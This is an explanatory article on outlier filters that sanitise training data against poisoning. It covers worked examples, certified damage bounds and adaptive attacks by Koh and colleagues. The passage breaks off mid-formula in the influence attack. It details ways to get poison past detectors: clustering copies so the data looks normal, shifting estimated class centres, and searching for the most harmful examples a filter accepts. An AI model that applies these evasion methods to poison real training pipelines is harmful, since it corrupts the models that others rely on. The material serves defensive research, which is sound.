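# Outlier filters for training data and the poisoning attacks designed to pass them

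## How outlier filters clean training data

Before a machine-learning model is trained, an outlier filter deletes the training examples that look least like the rest. Engineers use these filters against accidental errors, such as mistyped values, faulty sensor readings and wrong labels. Security researchers also use them against data poisoning, in which an adversary adds or alters training examples so that the trained model fails in a way the adversary wants. They usually call this practice data sanitization, which Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, describe as "an extreme version of data cleaning". The methods are much the same in both uses, but with data poisoning, the adversary who creates the bad examples may know how the filter works.

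### Training a linear classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers that describes the input (for an email, how often each word occurs) and y is the label, +1 or −1. A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by its own weight and adds the products. This sum is written θᵀx, where θ is the list of weights. The classifier predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs for which the sum is zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when x has two numbers.

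Training searches for the weights θ that do best on the training examples. A common measure is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx), which is zero when the sum θᵀx has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows steadily as the sum moves in the wrong direction. With θ = (1, 0), an example at (2.5, 1) with label +1 has a sum of 2.5 and a loss of 0, while an example at (−2, 0) with the same label has a sum of −2 and a loss of 3. A linear support vector machine uses the θ that minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that keeps the weights small.

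The hinge loss is unbounded. An example at (−200, 0) with label +1 has a loss of 201, as much as 67 examples at (−2, 0) with the same label combined, and training will shift the boundary a long way to reduce it. A defender therefore cannot safely train on unfiltered data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poisoned example can in some cases change an unprotected model arbitrarily.

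### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in their aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs, which amounts to a denial of service. A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger feature. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, illustrates indiscriminate and backdoor attacks with a street sign classifier. The indiscriminate attack rotates the decision boundary until the model takes stop signs for speed limits. After the backdoor attack, the model reads most signs correctly but answers "speed limit" for any stop sign that carries the trigger, such as a small patch.

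Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. In label flipping, the adversary leaves the input unchanged and gives it the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the adversary changes the input only slightly, so its label still looks correct to a human reviewer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers clean-label attacks realistic where the adversary does not control the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the platform may use anti-virus signatures to label it as malware or not.

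The aim of an attack affects how easily a defender can notice it. NIST observes that an indiscriminate attack usually shows up in the model's accuracy figures. By then, though, training is over and the model may be in use. A well-made targeted or backdoor attack leaves those figures almost unchanged, so the defender has more reason to look for the poison in the data.

### What the adversary can do and know

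The standard threat model for these attacks, which defines what the adversary can do, comes from Steinhardt and colleagues. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses a close variant. The defender starts with n clean examples, and the adversary adds εn poisoned ones but cannot alter or delete the clean ones. With 1,000 clean examples and a poison fraction ε of 3%, the adversary adds 30. This matches systems that constantly take in product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims, where an attacker may need only a user account to plant data but would have to break in to change stored records.

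Koh and colleagues cap ε at 3% in their experiments because real attackers might control only a small part of the data. Cinà and colleagues take the same view, and criticise studies in which the adversary controls nearly the whole training set, since attacks are unsurprisingly successful under those conditions.

The threat model places far fewer limits on what the adversary knows. The adversary sees the clean training data and knows the training procedure, including the filter. Koh and colleagues also let the adversary see the test data. Few real attackers would know so much. The justification is a principle of cryptography, which Steinhardt and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design because a determined attacker can often work the design out. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.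 A filter that withstands this adversary will also withstand weaker ones, but a filter that fails may still stop an attacker who knows less.

### The filter in four steps

Outlier filters discard training examples that look too different from the rest. This should remove the harmful ones, because an adversary has to supply something different from clean data to do harm. If poisoned examples resembled clean ones in every respect, training on them would be much like training on a little more clean data, and the model would hardly change.

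In the form that Koh and colleagues give it, the defender then takes four steps:

1. Fit a detector to the data. For the simplest detector, this means computing the average position of each class.
2. Give every example a score for how unusual it is, according to the detector.
3. Set a threshold for each class, typically so that a chosen share of the examples lies above it (5% of each class in their experiments), and delete those examples.
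4. Train the classifier on what is left.

A filter's feasible set is all the examples it would let through, including ones nobody has submitted. The adversary chooses poisoned examples from this set. The type of data limits the set further, since the defender can also reject negative or fractional word counts and pixel values outside the fixed range. Because the data sets are too large to read, the filters are automatic, and an example in the feasible set may still look absurd to a person. For instance, a list of word counts need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

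The data the defender uses in the first step matters a good deal. A fixed filter's rule does not depend on the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a text filter that accepts only documents containing only words from an approved list. Another example is the "oracle" filter, which knows the true distribution of the clean data. Nobody can build an oracle, but it is useful in analysis because an attack that gets past it gives defenders reason to worry about weaker filters. A data-dependent filter learns what is normal from the same, possibly poisoned, data that it cleans. Defenders can build this kind of filter, but poisoned examples can shift the detector as well as the classifier.

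A filter between these two types compares incoming data with a trusted reference set, a smaller collection of examples known to be clean. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method of this general kind, gives typical sizes of 100 to 1,000 examples. Another system, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data for this set by default, and its accuracy at detecting poison falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks toward 0.5%.

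### Five ways to score an example

The filters that Koh and colleagues tested differ only in the detector and the score. The centres (average positions) of the two classes are μ₊ and μ₋, and μ_y is the centre of the class an example is labelled as.

The first filter scores an example by its straight-line distance from its class centre, ‖x − μ_y‖, which treats every direction alike. The papers call it the L2 or sphere defence because the points that pass the filter for each class form a ball.

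The slab filter measures how far an example is from its class centre, but only along the line that joins the two class centres. Its score, |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|, is that distance multiplied by the distance between the two centres. The reasoning is that movement along this line makes an example look more or less like the other class, and that other directions matter less.

A small invented example shows how the two filters disagree. The positive class is centred at (2, 0) and the negative class at (−2, 0), so the centres are 4 apart. The distance threshold is 2 and the slab threshold is 6, which allows a movement of 1.5 along the line through the centres. All five examples below are labelled +1.

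| Example | Position | Distance score (limit 2) | Slab score (limit 6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.5, 1) | 1.12 | 2 | passes both |
| B | (2, 5) | 5 | 0 | passes only the slab filter |
| C | (−2, 0) | 4 | 16 | fails both |
| D | (0.2, 0) | 1.8 | 7.2 | passes only the distance filter |
| E | (0.8, 1.5) | 1.92 | 4.8 | passes both |

Both filters remove C, which sits at the centre of the wrong class, as a point with a flipped label would. B is far from everything, but in a direction that the slab filter does not measure, so only the distance filter removes it. D is close enough to its class centre to pass the distance filter, but the slab filter removes it because it lies almost on the boundary. E passes both filters. It still has a hinge loss of 0.2 at θ = (1, 0), so enough copies of it would tilt the boundary slightly. Running both filters leaves a smaller feasible set than running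 either alone, but they cannot empty that set without also deleting the clean data.

The third filter uses the training loss. The defender trains a classifier on all the data, including the poison, then scores each example by its loss under that classifier, ℓ(θ; x, y), and removes those with high loss. For a linear classifier this resembles the slab filter, except that the direction comes from training. Under θ = (1, 0), example C has the highest loss of the five, 3, and B has zero loss.

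The subspace filter suits data with many features. Each message in the Enron spam collection, one of the data sets in these experiments, is a list of 5,116 word counts, but a much smaller number of word combinations may account for most of the variation because words occur together in regular ways. The defender finds these combinations, the main directions of the data, with a singular value decomposition and places them in the columns of a matrix V. The score is ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖, the length of the part of x that the main directions cannot reproduce. If the clean data in the invented case all lay near the horizontal axis, that axis would be the subspace and B would score 5.

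The last filter scores each example by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the data, with k = 5 in the experiments, and removes examples with few others nearby. It needs no class centres and no model. For image and language models, defenders apply similar scores to learned features, the internal numerical representation a trained network computes for an input.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

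A filter is judged by its detection rate, the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false alarm rate, the share of clean examples it removes. Suppose a data set holds 1,000 clean and 30 poisoned examples, and the filter deletes the highest-scoring 5%, about 51 examples. At best it removes all 30 poisoned examples and 21 clean ones, a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 2.1%. At worst, all 51 are clean. In both cases the defender sees 51 deletions and does not know which examples were poisoned.

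A lower threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. The same trade-off appears with accidental errors. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained several classifiers and discarded examples whose labels the classifiers disagreed with. On five data sets prone to labelling errors, this improved accuracy significantly at noise levels of up to 30%. Discarding an example when a majority of the classifiers disagreed with its label removed more bad labels, but also more good data, than requiring all of them to disagree. Brodley and Friedl recommend requiring unanimity when data is scarce. For poisoning, *SAGE* reports that filters which assume no prior knowledge tend to throw away large amounts of clean data.

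### Where filtering for security came from

NIST credits *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) with the first sanitization procedure for unlabelled data. The paper dealt with anomaly sensors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues cut 300 hours of real traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. They then ran the models on every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic, and left out of the final training set any packet that too many models flagged as abnormal. They expected any particular attack to be brief and so to spoil only a few of the slices.

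Sanitization worked well on the traffic the researchers had collected. A sensor called Anagram caught none of the attack packets in the test traffic when trained on raw data and all of them when trained on sanitized data, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. A second sensor, Payl, improved less, catching between 61% and 87% depending on the host, partly because some attacks imitated the byte patterns of the site's ordinary traffic. The researchers then violated their own assumption by planting one attack packet in every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. As a remedy, they proposed that separate sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, so that an adversary would have to poison all the sites at once.

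Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They sent messages full of words common in legitimate mail. After training on these messages as spam, SpamBayes treated the words as evidence of spam. When the attackers controlled 1% of the training messages, it misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

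The Reject On Negative Impact defence measures how much a message harms the model rather than how unusual the message is. The defender trains a small model with and without a candidate message and drops the message if accuracy on a validation set clearly falls. In a preliminary test, this caught all the word-stuffed messages and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The defender does not yet have that email, so accuracy on the validation set may not fall.

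### Independent errors and coordinated poison

The argument for filtering, that harmful data must differ from clean data, still has wide support. Cinà and colleagues give it as the rationale for the whole class of defences. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), lists anomaly detection as a first line of defence, but concedes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks. The argument establishes that the poison as a whole must differ from the clean data, but not that each poisoned example must look odd by itself, and an outlier filter judges examples one at a time.

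Outlier filters usually work on accidental errors because these errors tend to arise separately. One clerk's mistake doesn't affect the next clerk's, so the wrong examples are scattered among correct ones, where a filter can pick them out. Learning algorithms can often cope with such errors even without a filter. The learning theory paper *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the classic result that if each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half, many efficient algorithms can, with some modification, still learn to arbitrarily high accuracy.

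An adversary chooses all the poisoned examples together, so it can place half a dozen of them close to one another. They are then each other's nearest neighbours, and the neighbour filter gives them all low scores even if the group lies far from all the clean data. The loss filter has a similar weakness. Fitting a cluster of near-identical examples lowers the total loss more than fitting a single stray one, so training tends to fit the cluster, and its members get low scores. Class centres are harder to shift this way. Adding 3 poisoned examples, each at a distance of 2 from the centre of 100 clean ones, moves the centre by only about 0.06. Against filters that use class centres, an adversary can instead search for the most harmful points that the filter accepts. Koh and colleagues combined the two approaches in attacks that get past all five filters.

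## Computed guarantees: how much damage can pass a filter

A filter that stops every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody thought to try. Because the number of possible poisoning strategies is nearly unlimited, Steinhardt and colleagues computed a certified bound, which is an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do under stated assumptions. The same computation produces an actual attack, and if that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

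### Deriving the ceiling

The defender cares about the test loss, the model's average loss on new inputs. Finding its worst case directly would require retraining the model on every possible set of poisoned examples. Four steps replace that worst case with a number that a computer can find.

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training examples. The two are close unless the model has overfitted, that is, adapted itself to quirks of the training set.
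2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that passed the filter. The hinge loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total. The new total is also the quantity that the defender's training minimises.
3. Assume that the filter removes no clean examples that matter. The defender then trains, in effect, on all the clean data plus the poison that passed.
4. Swap the order of two choices. In reality the adversary chooses the poison and the defender then fits the weights θ to it. Suppose instead that the defender had to fix θ first. The adversary would do at least as much damage, because it could tailor the poison to θ, so the loss in the swapped order is a ceiling on the loss in the real order.

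The swap makes the adversary's problem simple. With θ fixed, each poisoned example adds its own loss to the total, whatever the others do. The adversary's best choice is therefore to find the feasible example with the highest loss and submit εn copies of it. This gives

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × largest loss of any example in the feasible set.

Every choice of θ gives a valid ceiling. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on the data, so whatever the poison, the trained model's total is no higher than θ's, which is at most U(θ). A poor choice of θ only makes the ceiling too high to be useful. If all weights are zero, for instance, every example has a hinge loss of 1, so U is 1 + ε with any filter or none. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ with the lowest U. The hinge loss is convex, meaning its graph curves only upwards, and U is convex too, whatever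 the shape of the feasible set. The search therefore cannot get stuck at a false low point.

### A small calculation

Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, the adversary adds 3% poison, and the worst example the filter accepts has a hinge loss of 4. The ceiling is 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of at most 0.17 means the model gets at most 17% of examples wrong.

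A stricter filter shrinks the feasible set. The ceiling falls to 0.11 if the worst accepted example has a loss of 2, and to 0.065 if it has a loss of 0.5. No filter can lower the ceiling below the clean loss of 0.05. The assumption in step 3 also becomes harder to defend as the filter gets stricter.

The invented data from the previous section shows how a filter limits the worst loss. The class centres were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and θ was (1, 0). Under a distance limit of 2, an adversary can place a positive example as far over as (0, 0), where its loss is 1. The slab filter, with its limit of 6, allows it only as far as (0.5, 0), where the loss is 0.5. But the slab filter on its own is fragile. If θ tilts slightly, to (1, 0.1), a positive example at (0.5, −1000) still passes it and has a loss of 100.5. The distance filter blocks that example.

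### The matching attack

The algorithm searches for the lowest U over εn rounds. In each round, it finds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current weights, records U, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that example. The lowest recorded U is the ceiling. The εn examples the algorithm finds, one per round, make up an attack of exactly the permitted size.

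Training a model on the clean data plus these examples gives a loss that an adversary can certainly cause. The true worst case, measured on the training data, lies between that loss and the ceiling. Steinhardt and colleagues prove, for fixed filters only, that the gap between the two is no larger than the algorithm's average regret, which is the average amount per round by which its successive weights did worse than the best single choice in hindsight. Average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so on large data sets the loss from the attack is close to the ceiling.

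### Results with an oracle filter

The first experiments used a linear support vector machine with the oracle versions of the distance and slab filters. The datasets were MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from an existing image network.

With up to 30% poison, no attack the researchers tried pushed the test error above 4% on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish, where the certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. Their own attack did more damage than two simpler ones. Flipping labels was too weak, and a method that moves poisoned points step by step to raise the test loss seemed to get stuck. The strongest attack put most of its examples at almost the same place, on the edge of the feasible set.

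Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB data set has 25,000 reviews, each represented by counts of 89,527 words, and 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% even though the filter used the true class centres. The researchers attributed this to the large number of features, many of them irrelevant. If 100 features each vary independently by about 1, a typical clean example lies about 10 from its class centre. With 10,000 such features it lies about 100 away, and a distance filter has to allow at least that distance to avoid deleting most of the clean data. If the class centres are only 4 apart, an adversary can move an example a long way in a harmful direction and still pass the distance filter, and the slab filter restricts movement along only one line.

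The IMDB figure may also understate the possible damage. Word counts must be whole numbers, which makes the worst feasible example hard to find. The researchers ignored this requirement when computing the ceiling but rounded the counts to build the attack, leaving a wide gap between the two. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% test error on IMDB with the same 3% of poison, against filters fitted to the poisoned data.

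### Poisoning the filter itself

When Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the oracle with a filter that estimates the class centres from the poisoned data, attacks still did little damage on the two image data sets at 5% poison or less. At 30%, test error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

This can happen in the invented data with 100 clean examples, 50 in each class, and the same class centres as before. The slab limit is still 6, but the distance limit is loosened to 5, as data with many features would require. The adversary submits copies of one example at (−3, 6) with the label +1. This point lies beyond the centre of the negative class, and its hinge loss at θ = (1, 0) is 4.

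| Poisoned copies | Estimated positive centre | Distance score (limit 5) | Slab score (limit 6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter, any number | (2, 0) | 7.8 | 20 | removed |
| 3 | (1.72, 0.34) | 7.4 | 15.6 | removed |
| 30 | (0.13, 2.25) | 4.9 | 1.8 | passes both |

Each copy of the poisoned example pulls the estimated centre of the positive class towards it. When 30 of the 80 positive examples are copies, the centre moves 30/80 of the way, which is enough to bring the poison within the distance limit. The centre also moves upwards, which turns the line joining the two class centres by about 47 degrees. The poisoned example now lies to the left of the new centre, towards the negative class, and well above it. These two offsets nearly cancel along the tilted line, so the slab score falls sharply. The 30% attack on MNIST-1-7 worked the same way, with almost all the poison at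 one point that rotated the slab.

The certified result for 5% poison is also less secure than the oracle results. Each example now affects which others pass the filter, so the worst poison is no longer many copies of a single example. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct points, two in each class, are enough for the worst case. They can solve for the points' positions given how the poison is divided among them, but they searched for the division at random and may have missed the worst one. The proof that the attack's damage comes close to the upper bound also no longer applies.

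Some detectors update their centre with each new example they accept, so an adversary can move the centre gradually. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that flags anything further than a distance r from the centre. The fastest way to make it accept a particular malicious input is to send points at distance r from the centre, in the direction of that input. If the detector keeps only n examples, each point moves the centre by about r/n, so n points move it by a full radius. If the detector averages over all past examples, each new point counts for less, and the number required grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. But such a detector is slow to follow legitimate changes in the data. Kloft and Laskov prove that the adversary's progress has a strict limit if it controls only a small enough share of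 the traffic, or if the operator caps the false alarms that the moving centre may cause.

### Testing the two assumptions

The assumption in step 1, that the loss on the clean training data matches the loss on new inputs, has some support from theory. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a theorem under which, with probability 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)),

where ρ is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector, R is the greatest length of any input and n is the number of clean examples. For δ = 0.05 and ρR = 1, this comes to about 0.03 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.08 for Dogfish. At ρR = 1, however, an input can reach zero hinge loss only if it points exactly along θ, so a useful classifier needs a larger value, and the permitted difference grows in proportion. It can easily exceed the certified training loss, which was below 0.1 on both data sets. The theorem therefore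 makes the assumption plausible for large data sets and small weights, but does not establish it for these experiments. Forcing the weights to be smaller has its own cost. Koh and colleagues found that this can make a model easier to poison, because it becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples.

Step 3 assumes that the filter removes no important clean data, and whether this holds depends on the threshold. The slab filter tends to delete clean examples close to the decision boundary, which help to fix the boundary's position. An adversary who can shift the filter can also influence which clean examples it deletes. In the invented data, a clean positive example at (3, −3) passes both filters when the centres are correct. Once the 30 poisoned copies are added, it lies 6.0 from the estimated centre, so the distance filter deletes it. The ceiling is still computed as if the example were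 in the training set.

### Limits of the bound

The argument that any θ gives a valid ceiling relies on training to find weights at least as good as θ. This holds for convex losses, but neural networks have non-convex losses, and an adversary might steer their training into a poor solution that it cannot escape. Steinhardt and colleagues say their method could still generate attacks in that case, but that the ceilings would no longer be valid.

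The bound also covers only indiscriminate attacks, because it limits the average error. A model with a certified error of at most 7% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 7% of the inputs, and a targeted attack might aim for that. The bound does not cover backdoors either, since inputs that carry a trigger do not come from the clean data distribution.

Computing U requires the clean data, which a defender facing real poison does not have. The defender must also assume a value for ε. The researchers therefore present the bound as a way to "assess defense strategies in the design stage", not as a guarantee for a deployed model. A defender could test a proposed image filter on several known image data sets before using it on new data. The same filter gave very different protection on MNIST-1-7 and IMDB, which suggests that the test data should closely resemble the real data.

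### Online learning with a filter fitted on trusted data

Poison cannot move a filter that the defender fits once to a trusted reference set and then keeps fixed. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied this setup in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, for a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. Each example pushes the weights in the direction of yx, its label times its input. The feasible set, meaning the examples that pass the filter, therefore determines the directions in which an adversary can push the weights.

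In the easy regime (easy for the adversary), the feasible set of one class includes the origin and the points around it. The set therefore contains short inputs in every direction, and the adversary can steer the weights to any target with fairly few examples. A filter that only limits the length of inputs is always in this regime. In the hard regime, no accepted example moves the weights towards the target, so the adversary can't reach it with any amount of poison.

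In the invented data, both class centres lie 2 from the origin, so any distance limit above 2 puts the distance filter in the easy regime. Every positive example that passes the slab filter has a first coordinate of at least 0.5, and every negative one has at most −0.5, so every accepted example raises the first weight. If that weight starts at zero, the adversary can never make it negative and so cannot reverse the classifier, but can still inflate the second weight. In the hard regime, the adversary cannot reach a particular target, but the error rate may still be high.

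Wang and colleagues tested this on four data sets, with an adversary who tried to reverse the model. The slab filter had the widest hard regime, which held even when the filter let through 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The boundaries between regimes roughly matched the theory.

They then considered a weaker adversary, who supplies 10% of the stream at positions it does not choose and aims to cause errors throughout. The damage depends on how hard the task is to learn, which they proved with two extreme cases under a filter on input length. In the first, the input is a single number whose sign gives the label, and the adversary cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. The adversary can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, with a probability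 above 99%. Experiments showed the same pattern, with the lowest error on a breast cancer data set with nine features and the highest on IMDB.

These experiments also suggest that the assumption in step 3 is reasonable for a moderate filter but doubtful for a strict one. The error rate was usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed the poisoning but removed so much clean data that the model learned poorly.

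Defences that compare incoming data with a trusted set depend on that set being clean. *SAGE* cites a test of five such defences in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Most recent certificates bound the effect of poison on training itself, without modeling a filter. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, track a region containing all the weights that training could reach under any permitted poisoning. The method works for neural networks, but the region may be larger than necessary. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train thousands of models on noisy random samples of the data and certify the result of their vote, including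 against backdoors.

The worst possible attack can be computed exactly on a very small scale. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the poisoning, training and test as one optimisation problem whose solution is that attack. They applied the method to linear models with at most 320 training examples. On a data set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst set of flipped labels only when the adversary flipped fewer than six. If the adversary substitutes whole examples, the method requires them to come from a bounded region. The feasible set of a fixed distance or slab filter could in principle serve as that region, but the experiments do not include a filter.

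Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, come closer to the case of a filter. Their adversary adapts each poisoned example to the model's current state during training, but has to choose from a fixed permitted set. They suggest that this set can represent the adversary's need to avoid an outlier detector. As in the argument for U(θ), many choices give a valid ceiling. Here the choice is a function λ that assigns a number to every possible set of weights. The ceiling is the largest value, over all weights and permitted examples, of the current loss plus the expected change in λ at the next update. Over a long run the changes in λ cancel out, so the average loss cannot exceed this value.

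They computed such ceilings for linear classifiers with 1% to 5% poison, on pairs of image classes and on human ratings of language model answers. On the image data, every attack they tried caused less loss than the ceiling. For the classifiers, though, the permitted set was all inputs up to a certain length, which is a much looser restriction than a distance or slab filter. The proof also assumes that the set stays fixed, so it does not cover a filter that poison can shift.

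In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) analyzes a detector that shifts with its data. Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs unlike those a model was trained on, and some keep a memory of the outliers they have flagged and compare new inputs with it. If a normal example enters this memory by mistake, similar normal examples start to look like outliers, and more of them enter. If the chance of the next entry being wrong is a + bρ, where ρ is the share of wrong entries already in the memory, then that share settles at a/(1 − b) when b is below 1. With a = 0.02, that is 4% when b = 0.5 and 40% when b = 0.95. If b is 1 or more, wrong entries eventually fill the memory. Balachandran measured values of b just below 1, and in streams where outliers were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the entries in memory ended up wrong.

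The remedy is to judge each candidate only against a frozen reserve of normal examples, so that the memory does not affect what enters it. Balachandran proves a limit on the rate of wrong entries that holds for any amount of contamination, even if an adversary who knows the rule chooses the contaminating examples. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. The proof limits only the wrong entries in the detector's memory, not the error of a classifier trained on the data that passes.

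A frozen reserve also goes out of date. Detectors calibrated once on training data for a false alarm rate of 10% had a rate of 19.4% on later data because the normal inputs had drifted. Recalibrating on unlabelled data has a limit too, because natural drift can produce the same stream as contamination that imitates unusual normal data. Balachandran proves that if a rule keeps its false alarm rate to at most α under drift, and a fraction π of the stream is contamination, the share of contamination it is guaranteed to catch is at most α/(π + α(1 − π)). With α at 10% and π at 5%, that is 69%, so in the worst case at least 31% of the contamination gets through.

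## Experiments on linear classifiers: attacks built to pass the filter

Certified upper bounds on an attack's damage are least reliable for the filters engineers can build in practice, because those filters learn what is normal from the same data they clean. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters by searching for poisoned data that would get past all of them.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, trained on the Enron emails, the IMDB reviews, and the two image sets that Steinhardt and colleagues had used, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. The adversary could add up to 3% poison, or 124 messages added to Enron's 4,137 clean ones. The defender fitted one of the five filters to the mixture and deleted the highest-scoring 5% of each class. An attack counted as a success only if it raised the test error under every filter.

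### Attacks that ignore the filter

The filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The designers of those attacks had limited the amount of poison and kept the inputs valid, for instance by using whole-number word counts, but they had not considered whether a defender would notice the poisoned points. An attack optimized only to cause harm tends to produce extreme examples, because the hinge loss is unbounded, and outlier filters remove them.

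The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues designed is a partial exception. It stays within the limits of the distance and slab filters, but it always picks the highest-loss example those filters allow, so a filter that scores examples by their loss can catch it.

All five filters did very well in these experiments, where the attacker had not planned for filtering. Koh and colleagues went on to try other attacks, and they caution that testing a defence only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security.

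### Clustered poison

The filters differ in how much a handful of examples can change what they treat as normal. The nearest-neighbour, subspace and loss filters are sensitive to such changes, and an adversary can get poison past them by putting many examples in nearly the same place.

The nearest-neighbour filter is the simplest case, since any six identical examples score zero.

For the subspace filter, Koh and colleagues chose the smallest number of main directions that left less than 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained. Suppose 1,000 clean examples all lie in a few directions and have an average squared length of 100, for a total of 100,000. The adversary adds 30 examples of length 15, each contributing 225, which brings the total to 106,750. If all 30 point in one new direction, that direction accounts for 6,750, or more than 5% of the total, so the defender has to include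 it among the main directions, and all 30 examples score zero. If each points in its own new direction, the defender can leave out 23 of those directions, and the 23 examples stand out with a score of 15.

The loss filter keeps a cluster if the trained classifier fits it. Suppose there are 500 positive examples at (2, 0) and 500 negative ones at (−2, 0), and the penalty strength λ is 1. The adversary adds examples at (−80, 60) with the label +1. These are about 100 from the centre of their class, a distance that a filter for data with thousands of features may have to allow.

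| Poisoned copies | Weights after training | Hinge loss of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.06) | 37 |
| 12 | (0.50, 0.68) | 0 |
| 30 | (0.50, 0.68) | 0 |

Fitting a single copy would require a larger second weight, and the penalty on that weight would exceed the gain. With twelve copies the gain is large enough, so the classifier fits all of them perfectly and the filter removes none. The clean examples also stay on the right side of the boundary at this penalty strength, so the cluster passes the filter without damaging the model.

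### Two positions are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, for many linear models, clustering the poison in a few places doesn't require more of it. If an adversary can force certain weights on the defender with some set of poisoned examples, they can force the same weights with poison at only two distinct positions, one in each class.

The theorem has three conditions. The classifier must be a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, which is a similar linear model with a smoother loss. The filter must be fixed, so that the poison cannot change its feasible set. The feasible set of each class must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

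The reason is easiest to see with the hinge loss. An example with non-zero hinge loss pulls the weights in the direction yx, its label times its position, with a strength that does not depend on the size of the loss. Two positive examples at (−80, 60) and (−60, 80), both with non-zero loss, therefore have the same combined pull as two copies of their midpoint, (−70, 70). The midpoint also passes the filter, because the set of points that pass is convex. Repeating this replacement moves all the poison of one class to a single position. Examples with zero loss exert no pull, except that those exactly at the point where the loss reaches zero can. For logistic regression the pull varies with the loss, so the proof is harder.

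A ball around a class centre is convex, and so is the band that the slab filter accepts. The theorem's conditions fail in two practical cases. Filters fitted to poisoned data are not fixed, and the set of whole word counts is not convex, since the midpoint between a document with one occurrence of a word and a document with none has half an occurrence. In these cases the theorem is a guide to where strong attacks lie, but it guarantees nothing.

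Using only two positions also means the search takes much less computation. Placing 124 separate messages on Enron means choosing 124 × 5,116 numbers, more than 630,000, while two positions require about 10,000.

### Searching inside the feasible set

Clustering the poisoned points does little against the distance and slab filters, because 3% of the data hardly moves a class centre. But because the centres are stable, an adversary can predict the filters' limits fairly accurately before submitting any data. These limits are also loose when the data has many features.

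Koh and colleagues therefore write the attack as an optimisation problem. The adversary chooses poisoned examples from the feasible set to maximise the trained model's test loss. That loss depends on the trained weights, which depend on the poison, so checking one candidate means training a model. This nested optimisation, called a bilevel problem, is intractable to solve exactly here, so Koh and colleagues propose three approximations.

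**The influence attack** improves the poison in small steps. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example moved slightly, without retraining it. For a poisoned example at position x̃ among N training examples, the effect on the test loss is

∂L_test/∂x̃ ≈ −(1/N) · gᵀ H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃.

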